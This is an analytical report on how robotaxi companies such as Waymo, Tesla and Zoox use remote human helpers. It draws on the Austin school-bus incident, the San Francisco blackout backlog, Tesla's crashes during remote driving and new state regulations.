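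May Mobility blocks expired commands. The company mentions this under cybersecurity, next to unauthorised commands, so its main purpose may be to stop an attacker from recording a command and resending it later. The block would also stop some stale answers, but a time limit is a crude test of whether the scene has changed. If a command stays valid for five seconds and a cyclist enters the gap after one second, the block would not reject the command for the remaining four.

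Motional's car would detect that cyclist because it checks its surroundings again before it moves. It first stops or slows, describes the situation to a helper and proposes a plan, which the helper can approve or replace. If the car then detects an object in its path, it does not proceed, whatever the helper has suggested, so the age of the approval matters much less. Waymo's car did the same in the video with the cyclist.

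Zoox makes the boldest claim, that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", though it acknowledges that the images or sound a helper receives may be out of date. But the car can only compare guidance with its own interpretation of what its sensors detect. This works well when the car can see a cyclist whom the helper cannot, but badly when the car has misread the scene or has asked for help because it could not make sense of it.

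There is little outside evidence on how well any of these checks work. Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, to audit its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that Waymo followed the AVSC's guidance and that the work counted as assistance, not driving. As McNamara describes it, the audit covered training and daily practice, not how often the cars catch a wrong answer.

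### The school bus in Austin

The incident of 12 January 2026 is the best public test of the claim that cars reject bad advice. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that fold out from the driver's side, were extended. The street has two lanes in each direction and no divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this situation and stay stopped.

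An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo. The helper, in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

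Markey's office asks about two possible causes that both seem unlikely: a helper without an American driving licence and an outdated picture from a slow connection. Waymo's helpers with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove past. The answer "No" therefore seems to have been wrong throughout the exchange, so neither a faster network nor an expiry time would have helped.

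The NTSB has not yet explained why the helper said "No", so the following explanations are guesses based on the timeline. The question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a helper in a hurry may have answered only one part. The helper may have glanced at the lights between flashes. Four cars had just driven past the bus, so the helper may have thought nobody had to stop. Waymo judges its helpers by handling time as well as correctness, which could discourage a second look.

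### Why the car did not reject the answer

McNamara writes that the car can refuse any guidance it considers unsafe. Refusing is fairly simple when the helper proposes a path and the car can see a cyclist in it. In Austin the helper instead supplied a fact about the scene, and the car worked out what to do. The lane ahead was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. Passing a school bus is dangerous mainly because a child may run out from behind it, and by the time the sensors detect the child, it may be too late to stop.

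The car would have needed some other reason to doubt the helper, and its own view of the bus was the obvious one. How much weight it could put on this view depends on how sure it was. Suppose that helpers give the wrong answer to this question 3% of the time. If the car puts the chance of active signals at *p* before it asks, then after a "No" the chance should be

0.03*p* / (0.03*p* + 0.97(1 − *p*))

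The table shows the result for three values of *p*. The last column adds a second helper who also answers "No" and whose mistakes are independent of the first helper's.

| Chance of active signals before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 75% | 9% |

The ability to reject advice protects the car least when it most needs help. A car that is 99% sure should still rely on its sensors after the helper contradicts them, but it hardly needed the advice and may have asked only as an extra precaution. A car that is 50% sure has no grounds for rejecting the helper's answer.

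Even when a helper's "No" is probably right, the car should not always act on it alone. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance of active signals is below about 1%. One "No" lowers that chance from 50% to 3%, so the car should stay where it is and seek more evidence. A single "No" would be enough only if the chance started below about 25%. These numbers are illustrative, as Waymo has published neither its helpers' error rate nor how its cars weigh an answer.

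A mistaken "No" was also much more dangerous than a mistaken "Yes". The car had already stopped, correctly, and the "No" led it to make an illegal manoeuvre next to children. A mistaken "Yes" would only have made it wait briefly behind a bus it didn't need to stop for.

### Other buses and an earlier mistake

Waymo's cars have also passed school buses without a helper's encouragement. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo traces 12 citations between September and November 2025 to a software fault. An update had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus then calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

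The January incident happened after this repair, and the car moved after a person answered. Even if the software is kept from deciding that the car is in the way, a helper might still set the car in motion by mistake.

Waymo's cars have since passed more school buses. The NTSB added an incident of 25 March 2026 to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). On 9 November NHTSA opened a review of whether the November 2025 repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after the repair, and the agency wants to establish their causes (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The review may eventually show whether the helper's mistake in January was rare or part of a pattern.

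Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to notice the offence. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports come from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta depend on witnesses. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

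Hawkins's *A driverless Waymo got stuck in traffic*, published in The Verge, describes a 2021 case in which wrong advice caused trouble in a different way. A Waymo minivan could not handle orange cones at a right turn in Chandler, Arizona, and asked for help. Waymo later admitted that the remote specialist had "provided incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the car to resume its route. Before the roadside crew Waymo sent could arrive, the car reversed and blocked more of the road. It drove away as the crew reached it, stopped at another set of cones, and tried to leave again when they caught up.

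The problem grew after the wrong answer, because three parties were trying to sort out the situation and the car kept following its own plan while a crew was on its way. In Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, Smith is surprised that nobody ordered the car to stay put so that the crew could take over. Even if helpers otherwise only advise, they need to be able to order the car to stay where it is, and as long as staying is safe, the car must not overrule that order just because it has found a way forward.

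There may be more cases of wrong advice than the public record shows. In a crash report to NHTSA (2024), Waymo describes a car in San Francisco that stopped at a red light, then started forward before the light changed. The car braked when it detected a moped. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car. The car and the moped did not touch. Waymo does not explain in the report why the car started forward, so readers cannot tell from it whether the software or a remote helper made the mistake.

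### How to make a wrong answer less dangerous

The three remedies discussed here are inferences from the Austin timeline, not NTSB findings. The NTSB has not yet issued recommendations on the case.

One is to have a second helper look at the same scene, without seeing the first answer, when that answer would release a car that has stopped for a school bus. If the two disagreed, the car would stay put. In the example above, a second "No" lowers the risk from 3% to 0.1% for a car that started at 50%.

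That improvement assumes the two helpers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because both see the same video and answer the same badly worded question. If the second helper repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the risk after two "No"s would be about 1.5%, still above the 1% limit. Giving the second helper a different camera angle or a differently worded question would help. Checking everything twice would also be a lot of work for a team of 70, so Waymo would have to reserve the second helper for a few situations where a wrong answer is especially dangerous, such as school buses and railway crossings.

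Another remedy is to make staying stopped the default. After a helper answers "No," the car could set off only once its own sensors also found that the lights were off and the stop arms folded. Waymo's November 2025 repair was a partial step in this direction, because the cars no longer prioritize clearing the road over staying stopped for a bus. The new rule would apply the same priority when a human advises the car.

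The drawback is that the car would sometimes wait unnecessarily, such as when a bus had broken down with its stop arm out or the car had mistaken another vehicle for a school bus. A helper is most useful in these cases, and if the car always ignored the helper, it would block the lane indefinitely. As a compromise, the car could pass the question to the Event Response Team after a minute or two, and team members could release it only after watching the bus for several seconds.

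The easiest fix is probably to split the question of whether the vehicle is a school bus with active signals into three: whether it is a school bus, whether any red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out. Each "No" would then have only one meaning. The car could also send a clip of a few seconds, since a flashing light may be dark in a still image, and mark the part of the picture that made it stop.

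Showing the helper what the car has detected may lead them to agree with its suggestion without checking it. The risk is small when the car reports a school bus, because if it has mistaken a parked van for a bus and the helper agrees, the car only waits needlessly. The risk would be greater if the car suggested that the way was clear, so in that case the helper should see the video before the car's suggestion.

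Waymo could test all three changes without endangering anyone. McNamara writes that with every software release, the company checks that its cars refuse unsafe paths. In the same kind of test, Waymo could replay recordings of real school bus stops, give the car a false "No" each time, and count how often it sets off.

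## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: too many cars asking at once

Waymo's helpers can keep up on an ordinary day because the cars need help at different times and for different reasons. During the blackout on Saturday 20 December 2025, cars all over San Francisco had the same problem at once.

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's local customers, and traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns, and Waymo's cars follow the same rule. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also ask a helper for a "confirmation check" before it crosses, a precaution Waymo introduced in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and their requests came in faster than helpers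 could answer. Cars waited with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only about 2,500 cars nationwide, so this figure probably also counts stoppages, with some cars stopping several times. By either count, there was about one long stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed. Some cars may have been stuck behind others without requesting a check, but Waymo's statement that cars "occasionally" request one still seems to understate how often they did so that day.

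At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, officials described the effects on emergency services. According to SFCTA's summary, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Mary Ellen Carroll of the city's Department of Emergency Management testified that her dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

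Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. People who knew which car was blocking a fire engine couldn't reach the company, partly because other cars were requesting help with traffic lights.

### How the queue grows

An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog builds up. Suppose 20 helpers spend 30 seconds on each request, so together they clear 40 a minute. If cars send 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes for help.

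Even if the power comes back at that point and the cars return to sending 20 requests a minute, the helpers need another half hour to clear the backlog.

If cars solve 40% of their problems themselves and withdraw those requests before a helper opens them, 36 requests a minute remain, which the helpers can handle. A few requests will still arrive close together, but if the timing is random, the average wait stays below ten seconds. If cars withdraw less than a third of their requests, the queue keeps growing.

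Waymo's cars normally resolve most requests themselves and withdraw them, but a car can't resolve a dark traffic light by waiting if the light stays dark. A blackout may therefore lead cars to withdraw fewer requests as well as send more. If cars send 60 requests a minute and withdraw 80%, helpers have 12 a minute to answer. If cars withdraw only 20%, helpers have 48 a minute, and a queue forms even though cars are sending requests at the same rate.

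### Requests with one cause

A company that looks only at ordinary days can hire too few helpers. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 2% chance of sending a request in any given minute. If their problems are unrelated, they send an average of 20 requests a minute, and the total exceeds 40 in about one minute a month. Twenty helpers would look like twice as many as the company needs. But a blackout affects all the cars together. If it raises each car's chance to 6%, they send an average of 60 requests a minute until the power returns.

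The company could keep 30 helpers on duty at all times, but at least ten would be idle on almost any other day. It could also call in reserves. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Reserves have to arrive early, though. If ten more helpers log in after 15 minutes, 300 cars are already waiting. The 30 helpers can then clear 60 requests a minute, which stops the queue from growing but doesn't shrink it.

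### Which car to answer first

While requests exceed capacity, reordering the queue changes which cars wait, but not how many. Helpers can answer a few urgent requests first with little delay to the others. Suppose the 400th car in the queue is blocking a fire engine. If helpers answer in order of arrival, that car waits ten minutes. If they answer it first, each car it overtakes waits only 1.5 seconds longer.

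Urgent cases are harder to identify. A car can detect a nearby siren, but it may not detect that it is blocking the only route for a fire engine three streets away. Firefighters know when a car is blocking them, so their calls should be able to move it up the queue. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a triage system for operational problems.

Cars that block each other further complicate the order in which helpers should answer. Smith noticed in images from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three are waiting in one lane and a helper answers the last one first, the helper has spent 30 seconds without moving any car. By the time the front car leaves, the scene has changed, and the last car may have to request help again. If a third of all answers went to cars that could not move, the 20 helpers would free about 27 cars a minute instead of 40.

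Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which he has seen across the industry, can cause longer delays than a shortage of helpers alone would. If one stuck car is blocking two others, a system that treats each car as independent will not identify the front car as the one to answer. A dispatcher with a map of all the waiting cars could spot this quickly and free all three with one answer.

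### If no answer comes

If a car's request for help goes unanswered, its next move should depend on the request. A car stopped for a school bus should stay put, but a car at a dark traffic light already has a lawful way to cross. After 20 seconds, say, it could withdraw the request and cross when its turn comes. If it isn't confident enough to cross, it could turn right, or pull over and wait at the kerb, since almost any safe option is better than stopping in the intersection for as long as the queue lasts.

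Cars could also send fewer requests when helpers are overloaded. A request becomes less worthwhile as the wait grows, so the operations centre could send every car the current queue length, and cars could skip optional checks with helpers when the queue is long.

The objection is that the cars would become less cautious during a blackout, when police officers may be directing traffic by hand and drivers may be impatient or unsure whose turn it is. So a car should skip only those checks in which helpers nearly always confirm its plan. Waymo could identify these by counting how often a helper's answer at a dark signal changed what the car did. If that almost never happened, the checks added delay for little benefit, but if it happened in one case out of 50, dropping them would seriously reduce safety.

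A blackout could also take down the mobile network, and Smith raised this as a possible explanation before Waymo gave its own. It now seems unlikely to have been the main cause, because the requests did reach Waymo and formed a backlog there. But in an earthquake the network might well fail. No helper, reserve or message from headquarters could then reach the cars, so they would need a safe default that works without outside help.

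### One answer for the whole fleet

Waymo's main remedy is to notify its cars of an outage so that each one doesn't have to request help. According to Wang, Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said at the hearing that Waymo can now message the whole fleet during a regional outage, and that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

A car driving down a street with eight dark signals might otherwise send the same request at several of them, and the cars behind it would send it again. One message replaces all these requests, and Waymo has time to check it far more carefully than a helper can check an answer given in 30 seconds.

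The drawback is that mistakes are shared too. If helpers answer 7,000 separate questions and get 0.1% of them wrong, they will make about seven mistakes, in different places. A single message with the same error rate has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but a mistake in it would affect all 7,000 crossings.

A message that is true of the city as a whole can also be false at a particular intersection. Waymo writes that the police had to manage some intersections by hand during the blackout, and a car that treated those as four-way stops would be disobeying an officer. The power may also return on one street an hour before the next. The message should therefore give the car a fact, such as that signals in this area may be dark, and let it decide what to do at each intersection. A car that sees a working red light must stop regardless of the message. The message should also cover a limited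 area and expire unless someone renews it.

### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

Koopman told Fortune that the jams were an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said they did not appear to come from a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

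The invented example shows why timing matters. Suppose the company takes half its cars off the road, which cuts requests from 60 a minute to 30. If it does this after five minutes, 100 cars are waiting and the queue takes ten minutes to clear. If it waits half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and the queue takes an hour to clear.

Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed on Sunday afternoon. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called the company's chief executive to get its cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Pausing service does not move a car that is already stuck, so it takes time to have an effect. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves.

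Koopman separates software from management a little too sharply, because the cars' software determined when they requested a check, and Waymo has since changed that software. But he is right that managers could have reduced the number of cars that day without waiting for new software.

Waymo's first reply stressed the scale of the power failure, and a spokesperson said the company had "closely coordinated" with city officials throughout. That is hard to reconcile with 31 calls to the hotline and a 53-minute hold. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The company was more direct at the March hearing, where Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, apologised for the communication gaps and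 said Waymo now always keeps a line open for large events. Waymo has also given its hotline dispatchers more training.

Outsiders still can't tell whether this would be enough next time. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many helpers it has for its fleet, or when it would increase capacity. Its refusal to give the number of helpers is odd, because it had given Senator Markey that number two weeks earlier.

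### When someone on the street has to move the car

Even when help arrives quickly, a stuck car can keep blocking the road. A Waymo car trying to make a U-turn in Austin on 1 March 2026 stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios reconstructed the response from a bystander's video. A police officer reached the car about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on its side to contact Waymo. He could get in about 30 seconds later. He then took nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage.

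Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and the police reported no serious consequences. The procedure worked, but it depended on someone at Waymo responding promptly. An officer who followed it during the San Francisco blackout might have waited beside the car for most of an hour.

Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymo cars lined up at a nearby intersection, with ambulances stuck behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars through, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the crews contacted remote assistance, according to The Austin Chronicle. Remote help worked, but it came late because the cars had not responded to the crews' hand signals.

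On 30 August 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and the highway patrol turned traffic around. A Waymo car could not turn around, so a Waymo employee called 911 and asked for officers at the scene to drive the car away and find transport for its passenger. The Almanac reports that the car had tried to use the shoulder, then had to reverse out of the way of cars driving back along the shoulder to the nearest exit. A highway patrol officer eventually drove the car off the freeway.

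TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* found at least six cases in which first responders had to move Waymo's cars, although the company has its own roadside crews. Six is few for a service with hundreds of thousands of trips a week, but the cases tend to happen during fires, shootings and blackouts, when police and firefighters have the least time to spare. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo agreed with the city that it relied too much on first responders to remove its cars.

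Roadside crews can handle a car that breaks down on an ordinary afternoon, but they are less useful when an ambulance is waiting, because they have to get through the same traffic. For those few minutes, a police officer or firefighter already there will often be the only person who can move the car. That person needs a way to take control without relying on a busy hotline, and the car must not start driving again while they are at the wheel.

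### What California and Texas require

California has turned some of these lessons into deadlines. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, and the relevant part of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies from 1 July 2026 to driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds. A company must certify that:

- remote staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, whenever its vehicles are on public roads
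- officials near a vehicle can speak to such staff through a two-way voice device, also within 30 seconds
- remote staff can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs
- within two minutes of receiving an electronic order from emergency officials, the company will tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The 30-second limit covers calls from officials, not requests from cars. A company could meet it during a blackout while its cars waited 15 minutes for an answer. Moving helpers from the cars to the phones to meet the limit would make the cars wait even longer, so the company needs separate staff for the two jobs.

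The two-minute limit likewise applies only to sending the instruction, not to getting the cars out. A car stuck inside the area will stay stuck. The order would be more useful for keeping other cars away, such as the four or five that stacked up in Austin. This is clearly needed. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that in July 2026 the federal road safety regulator wrote to self-driving companies that some of their cars had driven through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and cones.

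The California DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists access to manual override systems among the requirements, but the rule is weaker than that suggests. Under Article 3.8, if a vehicle has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it to stop or move the vehicle. If it has none, an official may still have to go through remote staff.

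The DMV can also cut a company's fleet or limit where it operates, and can do so immediately if there is an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the DMV used those words in November 2026 when it ordered Waymo off California's freeways after problems in construction zones on Highway 101. Koopman and Cummings want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, so that a company has to show it can handle a mass failure before one happens.

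Texas relies more on plans that the companies write themselves. Under Senate Bill 2807, a company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver needs state authorisation and must submit a plan for how emergency crews should interact with its vehicles. The state could enforce the authorisation requirement from 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The Texas Department of Public Safety publishes 18 such plans on its website, including Waymo's, Tesla's and two from Zoox. An officer who works with several fleets may therefore have to remember several procedures during an emergency.

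### Wuhan and the November floods

The largest stoppage since the blackout, which had a different cause, came on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

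One passenger in Wuhan said he was stuck for nearly two hours on a ring road, with large trucks passing on both sides. His video, described in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, showed his calls to the car's help line repeatedly being cut off. He eventually got through on an ordinary customer service number. The San Francisco cars could still drive and were waiting for permission, but the Wuhan cars apparently could not move at all, so a shorter queue or a message to the fleet probably would not have helped. China then suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

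Waymo faced another citywide problem on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. This time it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That is close to what Koopman had recommended. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams, and one of them blocked a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets. Having fewer cars on the road limited how many could get stuck, but a remote helper can't free a car blocked by deep water by giving it permission to proceed.

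## Tesla's remote driving: the car hands over the controls

Tesla's helpers can drive a stuck robotaxi remotely. The other six companies that answered Senator Markey say their staff do not do this, although Waymo has an unused tool that comes close. Tesla wants the option so that a helper can "promptly move" a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The blockages in San Francisco and Austin show why that would be useful. In at least three cases, though, a helper took control of a Tesla and drove it into something.

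### When a helper may take control

Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, set out the conditions in a letter to Markey on 26 March 2026. When a car asks for help, the helper can give advice, change the car's path or send a simple command. For example, the helper can nudge the car forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its systems. If nothing else works, the helper may drive the car directly for a limited time. Steakley does not give a reason for each condition, so the second and third columns of the table are inferences.

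| Condition | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The helper has tried everything else | Remote driving where advice would do | The car blocks the road while the helper tries other options |
| Software assigns the helper to the car | Two helpers commanding one car, or a helper choosing the wrong car | Someone inside the car may also act |
| The car grants access | A helper steering while the software still drives | A confused car may refuse |
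| Driving starts from a standstill | A change of driver in motion | The helper may set off before understanding the scene |
| The connection is good | Driving by a frozen or badly delayed picture | The connection may fail after the car sets off |
| The car's systems are healthy | Moving a car with, say, faulty brakes | The self-check may miss a fault |
| Speed stays at or below 10 mph, with limited acceleration | Fast crashes and sudden lurches | The car may still hit something slowly |

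Steakley also writes that helpers can take control only at 2 mph or less, which seems to conflict with starting from a standstill. Perhaps a helper can take over while the car is rolling to a stop but cannot drive it until it has stopped. If so, the software needs a clear rule about whether the car or the helper brakes during that time, or both might fail to brake.

Remote driving also gives attackers a target. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks do not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither Aurora's staff nor an outsider can drive one remotely. Tesla has to protect the connection, so it uses encryption and a physical security device for logging in.

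Steakley gives no figure for delay. She also does not answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote help played a part, although two had happened by then. She writes that answering some of his questions would reveal trade secrets.

### The three known crashes

Tesla described the crashes in reports to NHTSA, which Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* quotes and summarises.

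In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. The remote helper took control, accelerated, turned left, went up the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation, and the helper drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, a car stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. While the helper was getting it out, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla calls a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt in Houston, and neither Austin car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

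There may have been more such crashes. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a personal newsletter, counts five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's latest crash reports, but it is unclear whether the operators were driving at the time of all five crashes. When Electrek examined Tesla's 22 reports, only the Houston one listed the driver as remote, so a count by that field would have found one crash instead of three.

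Crash reports leave out drives that end safely, which is why every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks. Three crashes would be a terrible record over 30 remote drives but much less worrying over 3,000, and Tesla has not published the number of drives. Its fleet is small, with about 26 active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston by one count that Electrek cites. If an average of 20 cars had each needed remote driving once a month from July 2025 to May 2026, there would have been 220 drives, and about one in 73 would have ended in a crash.

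Even without a crash rate, the reports suggest a low speed limit makes crashes milder but doesn't prevent them. All three cars were traveling below 10 mph, and the Houston car was going as slowly as Waymo's tool would allow.

All three also hit objects that were not moving, such as the fence. An outdated picture would not have hidden these objects, as it could a cyclist who had just arrived. The helpers may have misjudged the distance, been unable to see the object for another reason, or steered badly because the car responded late.

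The car's own sensors might have detected the fence and the barricade. Steakley does not say whether a Tesla can brake by itself while a helper drives. When Wolf and Diermeyer asked five experts to lay out the steps of remote driving, three had the vehicle monitor the helper's driving, but only one had it intervene if something went wrong. A car that is too unsure to choose a route may still recognise a fence, so it seems wasteful if its automatic braking is switched off when a human takes over.

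Tesla's reason for remote driving also doesn't fit these cases well. A car at the end of a residential road can usually wait for an employee to arrive. In both Austin crashes, an employee was already there (behind the wheel, according to Engadget) and could presumably have driven the car or at least braked. The public descriptions are short and may leave out an urgent reason to move.

The case for remote driving may get stronger as Tesla changes its cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a model that entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without a permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. A police officer could not simply get in and move it out of an ambulance's way, as one did with the Waymo car that March.

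### What the helper cannot see or feel

A helper who connects after the car has stopped will have missed things that someone already driving might remember, such as a low post beside the rear wheel or a child who has just gone behind a parked car. A replay of the last half-minute would show the helper some of these. Waymo's helpers can rewind the video, but Steakley does not mention a replay in Tesla's system.

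The helper must also judge distance from a flat picture and cannot feel the car move. In the July crash, a driver in the seat would have felt the wheels climb the kerb and might have braked before the fence. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of physical sensations and surrounding sounds among the known difficulties of remote operation. It also describes HAVOC, a project in which 15 people watched over ten automated trucks and dealt with five events, using a steering wheel and pedals for two of them. The participants felt they lacked the information to control the trucks properly and wanted a view all around the vehicle.

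The experts Wolf and Diermeyer interviewed also rated whether each of 57 items should stay on the helper's screen at each stage. The table gives some of their average ratings, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary).

| Item | Driving: during takeover | Driving: in control | Assistance: during takeover | Assistance: while helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Outside sound | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
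| Highlighted obstacles | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Steering angle | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Occupied seats | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Explanation from the car's software | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delay | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Someone about to drive the car remotely needs more information than someone who will only give advice. For example, they need to know the steering angle. If the front wheels are still turned left from the car's last attempt, the car will set off to the left even if the remote driver expects it to go straight.

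The experts valued an explanation from the software much more during the takeover than once the helper was driving. This makes sense because a helper should know why the car stopped before moving it, but has little time to read while driving. There were too few experts for small differences in the table to mean much.

Showing everything at once could make the important items hard to find. In the online test with 36 volunteers, Wolf and Diermeyer compared a fixed display with one that showed fewer items while the car drove itself. Volunteers took 65 seconds on average to finish with the reduced display, down from 77, and rated it easier to use. But they all used the fixed display first and then repeated the same scenario with the reduced one, so practice may explain much of the improvement. They also made more misplaced clicks with the reduced display, 14 compared with 10.

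A safer takeover could begin with a short pause, perhaps 15 seconds, in which the helper sees the replay, the reason for the stop and the views on all sides while the pedals and steering wheel remain inactive. On a quiet dead-end road the delay would do little harm, but on a railway crossing the helper would need a way to skip it.

### How delay affects steering

Delay matters more for driving than for advice because a driver constantly corrects the car after seeing how it has responded. If the picture takes 0.15 seconds to reach the helper and a command takes 0.15 seconds to reach the car, a car moving at 8 mph travels about 1.1 metres between the helper turning the wheel and seeing the effect on the screen. A helper who sees no response may turn the wheel further. The car then carries out both movements and turns too far, and the helper has to correct it with the same delay.

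The delay also means the car travels farther before it starts braking. At 10 mph, it travels 4.5 metres before the brakes engage if a driver in the car takes one second to react, and 5.8 metres if the remote helper in the example is driving. At 2 mph, the extra delay adds only 27 centimetres.

Research cited by Senator Markey's office found that a delay of 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance, but that does not make it a safe limit. Shorter delays may do some harm, and a slight loss of performance may be acceptable at walking pace but not at 30 mph. Companies need to measure the delay over the whole round trip, because that is how long a driver has to wait. At the median delay, the round trip would take about 300 milliseconds for Waymo's American helpers and 500 for those in the Philippines. McNamara says Waymo has never used remote driving because of its greater sensitivity to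 delay. According to Senator Markey's office, no standard limits the delay.

A sharper picture can increase the delay. Colley and colleagues cite a study by Kang and colleagues that compared image resolutions over mobile and Wi-Fi networks and found that larger images took longer to arrive. The helper may therefore have to choose between a detailed but slightly old picture, which is better for a tree stump, and a blurrier but more current one, which is better for a cyclist.

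Delay also limits how fast a car can be moving when a person takes over safely. Cummings and colleagues (2021), cited by Colley and colleagues, consider it unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. That leaves vehicles going under 10 mph or already stopped on the shoulder, which is close to Tesla's conditions for remote driving.

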